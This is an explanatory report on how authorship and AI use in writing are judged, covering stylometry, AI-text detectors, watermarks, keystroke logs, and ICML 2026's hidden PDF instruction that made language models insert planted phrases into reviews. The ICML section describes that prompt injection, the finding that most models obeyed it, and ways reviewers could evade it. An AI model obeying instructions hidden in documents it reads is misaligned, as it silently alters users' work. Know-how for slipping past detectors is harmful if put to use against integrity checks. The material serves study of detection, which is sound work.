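Length matters even when the two texts are of the same kind. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, since updated), a survey, cites a German test in which programs had an F1 score, which is close to ordinary accuracy in a balanced test like this, of about 0.78 on pairs of 25-word texts and nearly 1 on 900-word texts. The survey also cites a study of novels that put the minimum for reliable results at 5,000 words and found more than 60% false attributions at 1,000. The two results are hard to compare, because the German test was about whether two texts had the same author, while the study of novels was about how reliably a text could be attributed to a particular author. In either case, a polite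 refusal of 50 words is very little text to compare.

The comparison is more accurate when more of the person's earlier writing is available. In another study the survey describes, a program picking the author from among 50 Twitter users was right 51% of the time when it had 50 earlier tweets from each user, and 71% of the time when it had 1,000.

*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of genre and time on a German fan-fiction site where the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. The best programs reached an F1 of 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. A program trained on stories or forum posts lost about 0.2 when tested on reviews. Training on a mixture of genres helped a good deal, and a program trained this way reached 0.77 on pairs of one review and one forum post. This is much better than the results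 at PAN, though the texts came from a single website and the researchers had more training data.

A person's style also changes over time. F1 fell from 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart to 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. Much of the drop came after the first year. Students may change faster than hobby reviewers because universities try to teach them to write differently. A final-year dissertation may therefore differ from a first-year essay just because the student was taught well.

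*AuthBench* (2026), a test across many languages, genres and lengths, found that even the best models were far from perfect. One strong model, though not the best at verification, had an equal error rate of 15.7%, meaning that with the threshold set to make both error rates equal, it misjudged 15.7% of same-author pairs and the same share of different-author pairs. In the class of 1,000 with 30 bought essays, a model with those error rates would catch about 25 of the 30 and flag about 152 honest ones. Only one flag in seven would be right, which is about as good as the Deakin markers after their workshop.

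### Giving the comparison to a marker

Universities would normally use such software to help markers, not to replace them. *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2019) reports a test at Deakin University of an early version of Authorship Investigate, a program from the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin. Twenty-four experienced markers, drawn from five units, each judged 20 assignments, six of which had been bought. They then read the program's report on each assignment and could change their decision. The program had seven earlier assignments by each student for comparison, according to Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019).

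The markers caught 48% of the bought work without the report and 59% with it, and the false alarm rate did not change significantly. Across 144 judgements of bought work, that is about 85 correct flags instead of 69. This 11-point gain was smaller than the 24-point gain from the Deakin workshop. The markers in this pilot also started with a lower detection rate, and the report only raised it to about the rate of unaided markers in the two earlier studies.

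It isn't clear how much of the gain came from comparing styles. Every marker looked at the same assignments twice, and the second look alone may have helped. Turnitin's *Machine Learning Effective in Catching Contract Cheating Finds New Research* explains that the report covered sentence length and complexity but also gave each file's creation and last-modified dates, which can be strong clues unrelated to style. Turnitin funded the study and employed one of its three authors, although everyone had agreed beforehand to publish the results whatever they were.

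Dawson expected later versions to do better. But Thomas Lancaster, a contract cheating researcher at Imperial College London, told Times Higher Education that he had seen an essay provider advise students to hire the same writer for every assignment. The student's record would then be consistent, because the software would be comparing the ghostwriter's new work with the same ghostwriter's earlier work.

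### What AI changes

AI can affect the new text, the earlier writing or both. In the table, a false alarm means that the software flagged someone who contributed substantially to the text, and a miss means that it passed a text that an AI system wrote alone.

| Earlier writing | New text | Likely result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | AI text in the person's style | No match | None, unless the imitation succeeds, which is a miss |
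| Unaided | Own draft, AI corrects the grammar | Usually a match | Usually none |
| Unaided | Own draft, AI rewrites it | No match | False alarm |
| Reworded by AI | AI text with no human part | Match | Miss |
| Reworded by AI | Unaided | No match | False alarm |

Imitation has been less of a problem than one might expect. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite texts in the style of particular people, using samples of their emails, text messages or tweets. Six verification methods mostly rejected the results, though one was often undecided. Two of the methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. A likely reason is that GPT-4o varied its vocabulary more than real people do.

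The result may not last, because GPT-4o is an old model by now and Zeng and Nini did not test models with extra training on one person's writing. The experiment also covered many target authors but had the model rewrite only one source text in each of the three collections.

Polishing is more troublesome because the person may have done most of the work. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) had a small model rewrite blog posts and work emails from before the AI era for clarity and professionalism. A program identified the right blogger out of 50 for 81.5% of the original posts but only 15% of the rewritten ones. For emails by 20 people, its accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google had similar effects. Telling the model to preserve the author's voice did not help much.

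Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy far less than a full rewrite did. On blog posts, a second program, which used word and character counts, lost 5 percentage points after light correction and 38.5 after a full rewrite. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but with rewritten posts accuracy levelled off at about 50%, even as more were added. These programs chose from a fixed list of authors, so the experiment did not directly measure false accusations. But a text that no longer resembles its author's other writing will probably fail a verification test too.

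The news articles in the same study were an exception. Each journalist covered a regular subject, and the first program, apparently going by topic, was almost as accurate after the rewriting as before (about 70%). A program that relies partly on topic may therefore also mistake an agent's email for the landlord's if the email is about her usual business.

People can't easily put their own style back into an AI draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded right. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but the edited texts were still more like AI writing, and more like other participants' edited texts, than like the person's own unaided writing. The participants felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well as their unaided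 writing did. Someone flagged because a text doesn't match their earlier writing could therefore honestly say that it sounds like them.

The same convergence causes misses when the earlier writing contains AI help. Kiefer and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI assistance made different writers look more alike, so programs wrongly matched their texts. If a student has put seven essays through an AI system, an eighth that the system wrote alone may fit the record well. An essay the student writes unaided might then stand out instead. No study here tested either case directly, but both would follow from the results on rewriting.

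It is unclear how common the problem already is. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop in accuracy for texts from 2023 to 2025, but they did not know which of their writers had used AI. Writing from before ChatGPT's release is little help for students. Someone who starts university at 18 in 2026 was about 14 at the time, and few people write at 18 as they did at 14. A university could collect supervised writing samples instead, but an hour's writing in an exam room is a different kind of text from an essay written over two weeks, so this would run into the same difficulty seen at PAN.

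Even a perfect comparison would show only who worded the text, which is one part of what a person can contribute. The landlord's refusal email would not match her earlier ones whether she chose the tenant herself and asked an AI system to phrase it, or her agent made the decision and wrote the email alone. The wording matters a great deal for copyright in a text, but under the data protection rules the question is who considered the application. If the agent rejects the applicant by changing her status on a letting website, or claims a refund on a television, there may be no prose to compare.

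## Estimating how much of a text came from a machine

A detector for AI text estimates how likely it is that a language model produced the wording. It uses only the text itself, so it needs no earlier writing by the author. Some newer tools also estimate how much of the text the model wrote, or whether the ideas came from a person.

### How a detector scores a text

One approach measures how predictable the text is. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and usually picks one of the likelier ones. A detector can run a language model over a finished text and look up the probability of each token that actually appears. The usual summary is *perplexity*:

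perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If a model gives four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.08, the product is 0.0032 and the perplexity is 4.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words each time. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.01, the perplexity is 17.8. People use unlikely words more often than models do, so low perplexity is evidence that a machine wrote the text.

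In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to measure the perplexity of film reviews, news, encyclopaedia entries and scientific abstracts. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The human texts averaged 17.7, the same texts edited by the model averaged 8.0, and texts the model wrote from a brief averaged 4.2. These conditions favoured detection, because the same model did the writing and the scoring, and a university rarely knows which model a student used. With an older model, GPT-2, the edited texts were no more predictable than the human ones. People also write predictable text, such as a landlord's polite refusal, which is full of stock phrases whoever writes it.

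The other approach trains a detector on labelled examples. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 AI models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that an American journal had published before ChatGPT existed. They trained a small language model on about 3,200 originals and one rewrite of each, teaching it to score rewrites higher. They then set the cut-off score so that the detector flagged 1% of some 31,000 other human abstracts. The person who sets up a detector this way can choose its false alarm rate, at least for texts like those used to set the cut-off, but that choice also determines the share of AI texts it catches.

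A trained detector can learn any pattern that separates its training examples, but it may do poorly on unfamiliar text. Four free detectors that had not been trained on these abstracts missed more than two thirds of the rewrites from every model.

### Error rates on fully generated text

The best detectors now make very few mistakes when a text is either all human or all machine. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors using about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only the text and a set of instructions, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One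 of the researchers works for Pangram, so the study is not an independent test of that detector.

Several other groups got similar results. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a hit rate of 97.3% and a false alarm rate of 0.3% for Pangram 4, though its team shares several members with Desai's. In a small check for *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on texts from recent models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai scored lower because it flagged more human text.

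| Test | Detector | Machine-worded text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram and GPTZero | 100% | 0 of 200 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno (AI rewrites of human abstracts) | Pangram 3.3.2 | 20% to 94%, depending on the model | 1 of 5,000 |

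Suppose that in the class of 1,000, the 30 dishonest essays are entirely AI-written and the other 970 entirely human. A detector that made no false alarms in 9,687 texts could still have a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.03%. Even at that rate, a detector that catches 97% of AI-written essays would find 29 of the 30 and probably flag no honest students. In a class with the same number of bought essays, at most a third of the Deakin markers' flags would have been right.

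These rates apply to clear-cut verdicts. Detectors also have a middle label, "mixed", and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and less confident verdicts as AI use. The risk of a false alarm also grows when one person submits several texts. If errors are independent, a 1% rate per essay gives an applicant who sends five essays a nearly 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

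Detectors disagree more often on real-world text than their benchmark scores suggest. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed, and nobody knows which detector was right in those cases.

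### What happens when a new model comes out

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a model Meta lets anyone download. Pangram's miss rate also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. The task was harder than spotting text written from scratch, because each model worked from the key points of a real abstract. Pangram has since retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

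Their own detectors had the same trouble. A detector trained on a model's rewrites caught nearly all of that model's other rewrites. A detector trained only on earlier models from the same company usually still caught more than 85% of a newer model's rewrites, but it caught only 27% of GPT-5's and 4% of Muse-Glimmer's. Those two models' vocabulary also differed the most from that of their predecessors.

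Running 23 specialised detectors together, one for each model, caught almost all the machine text but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

A flag therefore deserves more trust than a clean result. If all 30 AI essays in the class came from a model that Pangram catches only 20% of the time, it would flag 6 of them and almost no human essays, so a flag would be good evidence of machine wording. A clean result would prove very little, because the other 24 AI essays would also get one.

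### When a person and a machine both worked on the text

Most essays in a real class are probably neither wholly human nor wholly machine-written, and experts disagree about how to label such texts correctly. Some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on these mixed texts.

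Detectors can flag people who use AI only to tidy their prose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of a set of abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after an AI system had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts. In a test by Rajendhran and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged 55% of human essays after minor corrections and 94% after a rewrite that kept the content. These flags are correct if the rules ban AI, but not if they allow polishing.

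The PAN workshop, which ran the authorship competitions, tried finer categories in 2025. Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Unibuc*, list the six:

| Category | How the text came about |
|---|---|
| Fully human-written | A person wrote it without AI |
| Human-initiated, then machine-continued | A person wrote the start and a model completed it |
| Human-written, then machine-polished | A person wrote it and a model refined it |
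| Machine-written, then machine-humanized | A model wrote it, and later changes obscured this |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | A model wrote it and a person revised it |
| Deeply mixed | Human and machine passages alternate without a clear boundary |

Their system scored above 99% on practice data for the simpler task of separating human from AI text. On the six-way test, it was right 51% of the time. On average, it recognised 44% of the texts in each category, where random guessing would give 17%. Its accuracy on the six-way practice data was 54%, but rose to 92% when the team left out one collection that was missing from the training data. The system had apparently learned the characteristics of the training collections better than those of the categories.

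Even a classifier that labeled every text correctly would not show how much a person contributed, because "machine-written, then human-edited" covers both an editor who checks and rebuilds an argument and one who only moves two commas.

### Putting a percentage on the human share

Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, tried to estimate the human share of a text as a percentage instead of sorting texts into categories. They took abstracts of computer science papers, picked a random number of sentences from each and told ChatGPT to write an abstract based on those sentences. They treated the chosen sentences as the human contribution.

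To train a detector, they needed a "true" percentage for each text. They used BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. For each token in the prompt, it finds the token in the output with the closest meaning and records how close the match is. The average over the whole prompt is the recall, *R*, which usually lies between 0.3 and 1. They then stretched the scale to run from 0 to 1:

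human share = (*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min)

If the lowest recall in the data is 0.3 and the highest is 1, a text with a recall of 0.72 counts as 60% human.

The "true" percentage therefore measures how much of the prompt appears in the output. The paper separately measures how much of the output came from the person. A short prompt could in principle score high if the model used all of it and then added a page of its own. The formula also counts everything in the prompt as human, even notes the user copied from another chatbot.

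The finished detector needs only the output text. Its estimate fell within 15 percentage points of the defined value for 98% of new ChatGPT texts, but for only 70% of texts by Claude 3. Ten people also read 55 texts and marked the words they thought a human had contributed. Their estimates correlated with the formula's at 0.52, or 0.64 after the researchers removed outliers. The formula measures something related to what readers mean by human involvement, but an estimate such as "60% human" is far too imprecise to decide a case.

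*MixDetect* (2026) aims only to measure how heavily AI edited a human text. Its score had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the number of words changed. The score is useful for spotting heavy rewriting, but someone who knows what they want to say may ask for heavy rewriting because they write badly.

### Levels and kinds of AI help

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, object that the degree of AI involvement is "ultimately a property of the authoring process", which a detector's score cannot simply recover. They assigned each text to one of four levels according to the prompt used to produce it. The lowest level is purely human text. At the "low" level, a model rewrites the text sentence by sentence with minimal changes. At the "high" level, it may restructure the text but keeps the human's facts. At the top level, it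 receives only a short opening and makes up the rest.

Their detector was right 73% of the time on introductions to scientific papers with AI versions from GPT-4o, and 99.7% of the time on five-sentence stories with AI versions from Claude Sonnet 4. On news articles, it scored about 98% when trained and tested on the same model's texts, and between 90% and 94% when tested on the other model's. The detector may partly have learned to recognise the prompts, because each level of AI involvement was produced with a fixed style of prompt. Real users go back and forth with a model several times, which the researchers say is hard to simulate at scale.

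In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of collaboration in Chinese. They started with 5,000 human texts and had six models produce more than 240,000 variants by filling gaps, rewriting, or writing from prompts of increasing detail. For comparison, the models also continued short human openings. Across 17 detectors, the average AUROC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) was 12% lower on the collaborative texts than on the continuations.

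More detailed prompts made detection harder. The average AUROC fell from about 0.75 when the prompt gave only the task to 0.66 when it also supplied the key content and genre conventions. A person's instructions evidently leave some trace in the wording. But a low score doesn't prove that a person gave detailed instructions, because many of these detectors were already weak. Finding the boundary between human and machine passages was harder still. When a model had written only the last 15% to 35% of a text, one tool built to find such boundaries reported none in 71% of cases.

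*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that AI editing changes style differently from AI writing, not just to a lesser degree, which makes it hard to measure both on one scale. Text written by models has a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it spreads its words more evenly. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy. Simple style features could distinguish edited text from generated text, but were much worse at distinguishing it from human text. The result depends on the measure, since text edited by Llama 3 fell between human and generated text on perplexity.

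Chang and colleagues propose having the model mark its own output. The model first classifies a request as editing or as writing from a brief. Each role has its own random half of the vocabulary, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose tokens from the half that matches the request. Anyone who knows the two halves can then count how many of a text's tokens fall in each. In a text of 200 tokens, about 100 should fall in each role's half by chance, and 130 would fall in one of them by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. The method classified texts correctly as human, edited or generated 86% of the time with GPT-2 and 90% with Llama 3.

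This only works if the company running the model cooperates, and it can't be used on texts that already exist. The mark also records only the type of request, so a complete report that the user spends a day checking gets the same mark as one sent unread.

### A detailed plan and a one-line prompt

Suppose a safety inspector spends a day in a factory, notes every fault with its cause and remedy, and asks an AI system to turn her notes into a report. A colleague who stayed at home types "write a safety report on a furniture factory". A detector that looks at wording may give both reports the same score because a machine wrote every sentence of both, even though the inspector supplied nearly everything that matters in hers.

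Rajendhran and colleagues tested this kind of case by reducing human web documents to outlines and giving AI models prompts at six levels of detail, from the bare topic to the full outline with an instruction to add nothing. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the texts written from full human outlines, which is correct as a judgement about wording.

The detector IdeaLens tries to identify whether a text's ideas came from a human or an AI. One language model outlines what each passage does and claims, and a second classifies the outline. The second model was trained on outlines of web documents that Pangram had labelled as all human or all AI, on the assumption that the ideas and the words in such documents have the same source. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the texts written from a bare topic but only 7% of those written from a full human outline. When the outlines came from AI, it flagged more than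 96% at every level of detail.

The reverse case was harder. Seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from AI outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories, and Pangram flagged 8%. General-purpose models have begun to do better. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 97% of a sample of 860 documents.

This comes closer to what the inspector would want a detector to recognise. But the test outlines came from finished articles, so they were unusually complete, and most people give a model much less. IdeaLens was also trained on documents of at least 500 words. The landlord's refusal makes only one important point, that the answer is no, so it would give IdeaLens little to analyse.

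A person can also judge ideas that are not their own. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI". The editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens gave a 98% probability that the ideas were also AI-generated, although Rajendhran and colleagues point out that this is not direct evidence of how he wrote it. Even if the ideas did come from AI, the piece could still express his genuine opinion, because he could have read the argument, checked it and agreed with all of it.

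### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to detect AI use without judging style. For its 2026 meeting, ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to assess the paper or write the review. Everyone under Policy A had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

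*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post on the conference blog by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the check. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF that human readers couldn't see, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

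ICML's organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", named by authors to review in return for having the authors' papers considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. (The post first linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers, which the organisers corrected on 26 March.)

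Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They wanted a false alarm rate that did not depend on how people write. An ordinary detector may repeatedly flag the same reviewer because their natural style resembles a chatbot's. Here the organisers drew the two phrases at random, so the choice did not depend on an honest reviewer's style.

If an honest review happens to contain five phrases from the list, the chance that they include both of the paper's phrases is about (5 × 4) / 170,000², or 1 in 1.4 billion. If 795 reviews are 1% of the total, ICML had roughly 80,000. Even if all of them were honest and each contained five listed phrases, the chance of any false alarm would be about 1 in 18,000. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of any false flag among the Policy A reviews at 1 in 10,000. That figure covers only coincidental matches.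 A reviewer who found the hidden instruction and quoted it in a complaint would also be flagged, so a person checked every flagged case.

Nobody knows how many AI-written reviews the check missed. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but that rate applies only when a model receives the marked PDF and nobody changes its answer. Dividing 795 by 0.8, which gives about 1,000, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many reviews broke the rule. A reviewer could remove the instruction, reword the review, or give the model only rough notes. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and the organisers say it may catch only the most careless cases. They would need to know how many Policy A reviewers used AI in each of these ways to calculate the hit rate.

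The two phrases prove that a language model helped produce the review, but not that the reviewer left the thinking to it. The reviewer may have uploaded the paper and pasted the answer without reading either, or may have spent a day on the paper, reached a verdict, and then given the model the PDF and some notes to write up. Either would break Policy A, so ICML didn't need to tell them apart. The organisers say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

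Under Policy B, that difference would have determined whether a reviewer had broken the rules. Reviewers under that policy could upload a paper to a suitable model and have it polish their finished review, so the phrases could appear in a legitimate review. ICML took action only under Policy A. Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything they submitted.

Other conferences have made different choices. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to its 2026 position paper track and rejected 178 of them, or 18%, without review, as Nakajima and Mizuno report. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was more cautious. It used detectors only to choose which papers and reviews to examine more closely, and said it would act on a suspect paper only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references that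 do not exist. An invented reference is weaker evidence of AI use than two planted phrases, since people can invent references too. But it is better evidence of a lack of judgement, because anyone who looked it up would have found that it doesn't exist.

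## Recording the work while it is being done

A detector may give the same score to the safety inspector's report and the report from the colleague who stayed at home. A *process record* is data that a computer captures while someone is working, such as keystrokes or saved versions of a document. It would easily separate the two, because the inspector's record would contain a day's notes and the colleague's only one line.

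### What a record holds

The most detailed kind of record is a keystroke log. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, used a logger that runs inside a web page. It records when the writer presses and releases each key or mouse button, where the cursor is, how long the writer pauses between actions, and what changes in the text. It also labels each change, for example as typing, deleting or pasting. A reader could use the log to replay the writing of an essay from the first word, including sentences the writer later removed.

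Saved versions are cruder because a copy stored every few minutes shows how the document grew but not where the writer hesitated. Either kind of record will show if 800 words appeared at once, which means they came from somewhere else. That could be a chatbot or the writer's own notes. A university can disable pasting, but students can still retype text from another screen, so most of the research is about telling composing from copying.

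### Composing and copying

Crossley and colleagues use a standard model of writing with four parts. The writer thinks of something to say, puts it into words, types the words, and evaluates them, often going back to change them. Someone copying a finished text mostly just types, with a little checking for typing errors.

The difference affects the timing of keystrokes. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) puts typical planning pauses at one to five seconds. They tend to come where the writer starts a new point or a complicated phrase. During fluent typing, the gaps between keys last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

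Crossley and colleagues hired 4,992 people online to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes, then had online workers retype 500 of the better essays. The original writers paused more often before words and sentences, deleted more, and went back to insert or revise something more often than the copyists, who worked more or less straight through. A model trained on the keystroke logs distinguished the original writers from the copyists with 99% accuracy.

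That is probably too optimistic for real use. Different people did the composing and the copying, at different times, so the model may partly have learned to tell the two groups apart. The copyists also had no reason to hide what they were doing. In an earlier study that Crossley and colleagues describe, 36 people did both tasks, and a model classified only 78% of the texts correctly. But those texts were very short, and the people copied a fable but composed emails, so the two results are hard to compare.

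Typing speed is a poor clue to whether someone is composing or copying. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing* describes 463 American eighth-graders who typed rather slowly when copying an article and fairly fluently when drafting an essay. In another study, of 62 people, composing was slower than copying. The children had to keep looking back at the article between words, whereas a good typist can copy quickly. A rule that treats slow typing as a sign of composing would misclassify many of the children.

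### Pausing before difficult words

Condrey tries to capture composing in a single number. Each word gets a complexity score, which could be how unexpected the word is after the two before it. The program also measures the gap between keystrokes just before the word. It then ranks the words by complexity and by gap, and calculates how well the rankings agree. This is Spearman's rank correlation, which, when no two words tie, is

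ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of words and *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. The result is 1 if harder words always follow longer pauses, and about 0 if there is no relationship. Here is an invented example with five words:

| Word | Complexity rank | Pause before it | Pause rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 150 ms | 2 | 1 |
| council | 3 | 120 ms | 1 | 4 |
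| should | 2 | 400 ms | 4 | 4 |
| subsidise | 5 | 900 ms | 5 | 0 |
| ferries | 4 | 300 ms | 3 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The measure compares a writer's pauses only with that writer's other pauses, so typing slowly does not lower the score.

However, the values for composing and copying come from different people. The composing values come from a study of ten people and from KLiCKe, a collection of student-style essays by American adults. The copying values come from other collections, one with 168,000 participants. *The KLiCKe Corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) explains that the KLiCKe writers did some copying too, but only in short typing tests, such as typing one sentence repeatedly for 30 seconds. Some of the gap between 0.15 and 0.35 could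 therefore come from differences in the people or the texts. Condrey leaves a study of the same writers doing both tasks to future work.

Condrey also trained a simple model on seven timing measures, including a stand-in for the correlation, from the logs of 4,971 KLiCKe writers. The model classified each writer's sessions after training on all the other writers. Its AUC (the same metric as the AUROC in the PAN competitions) was 0.83, meaning it would rank a random genuine session and a random copied one correctly 83% of the time. The two most useful measures were how varied the gaps were and how much each gap resembled the previous one.

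The copied sessions in this test were four kinds of simulation, and Condrey does not explain how they were produced. Condrey also works for Writerslogic, an authorship-verification company. Crossley and colleagues apparently took their genuine essays from KLiCKe, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

An AUC of 0.83 would not be enough to justify accusing anyone. If the scores for genuine and copied sessions follow bell curves of equal width, the equal error rate would be 25%. In the class of 1,000, with 30 copied essays, the model would catch about 22 of the 30 and flag about 240 honest students, so only one flag in twelve would be right.

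### Keystrokes in essay tests

*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) reports that researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams, detected copying with more than 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and more than 90% in data from a real large-scale assessment. If 90% accuracy means a 10% error rate on both kinds of essay, the method would catch 27 copied essays in the same class and flag 97 honest ones. That is better than Condrey's model, but most of the flags would still be wrong.

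The assessment study by Jiang and colleagues also looked at fairness and, according to Condrey, found negligible differences in errors between demographic groups, apart from a small one by gender. But a model can make similar errors across demographic groups and still fail people who type in an unusual way, since there may be only a few of them in each group.

Duolingo, which offers an at-home English test, has worked on the same problem. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the sequence of keystrokes. The network did better than models that used only summary figures, such as average pause length, presumably because those figures leave out the order of pauses and corrections.

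Hao and Fauss see keystroke logs mainly as a supplement to text detectors, which become less reliable as people edit AI text. Someone who retypes a chatbot's essay and changes some words may produce a text that no detector flags, while the log still looks like copying. ETS does not expect such software to replace human supervisors.

A marker would struggle to check the software's result by reading the log. Condrey cites a study in which models distinguished composing from retyping AI text with an F1 score above 97%, while human evaluators did no better than chance. An accused student might therefore face a score that no one present could confirm from the log.

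Even a correct verdict that someone composed the text while typing does not establish whose ideas it contains or who typed it. A student who asks a chatbot for an argument and puts it into their own words is composing, and will probably leave a log that looks like it. So will a hired writer who uses the student's keyboard. People can also imitate timing data, so a natural-looking log does not prove that anyone composed the text.

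### What recording costs the writer

Typing rhythm can identify people. Hao and Fauss describe a test on 3,110 people who had each taken an exam twice. A program compared pairs of essays and decided from the typing alone whether the same person had written both. Its equal error rate was 4.7%. Fingerprint matching is much more accurate, at around 0.2%, but the typing test is good enough to help catch an impostor in an exam. A log collected to check one essay could also help somebody recognise the writer elsewhere.

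As a safeguard, Condrey proposes rounding each gap down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds. This changes a one-second planning pause by less than 0.5% but can change a 100-millisecond gap by up to 5%, so it should blur the typing rhythm more than the pauses. The rounding would probably not hide much, since an earlier study that Condrey cites found that a much coarser clock, of 15 milliseconds, raised the identification error rate by only 4.2%. Condrey has not tested the rounding on real logs.

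A log that stores the text also contains whatever the writer deleted, which may include an angry sentence or a private detail. Storing only the timings avoids this but removes most of what a person could use to explain how they worked.

Condrey lists many people whose typing doesn't fit the model. A tremor or another motor impairment makes gaps longer and more variable. Screen readers and eye-controlled keyboards add delays that have nothing to do with thinking. Someone who dictates leaves no keystrokes until they start correcting. People writing in a second language may pause before difficult words even when copying, which would make a copied text look composed, an error in the writer's favour.

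People who draft on paper really are copying when they type up their draft. In the study of 62 people, the participants also retyped their own essays, and the logs differed from those of the original writing. A student who drafts by hand could therefore be flagged for copying their own essay. If the student kept the paper draft, it would be far better evidence than the log.

As a remedy, Condrey recommends comparing each person with their own usual behaviour. However, *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, a study of middle-school pupils, found that most features varied a lot within the same pupil from one task to the next, and only a few basic timing features were moderately stable. Those few are similar to the features that identify a typist, whereas the evidence of composing lies largely in planning and revision. A personal baseline may therefore be better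 at showing who typed an essay than whether they composed it.

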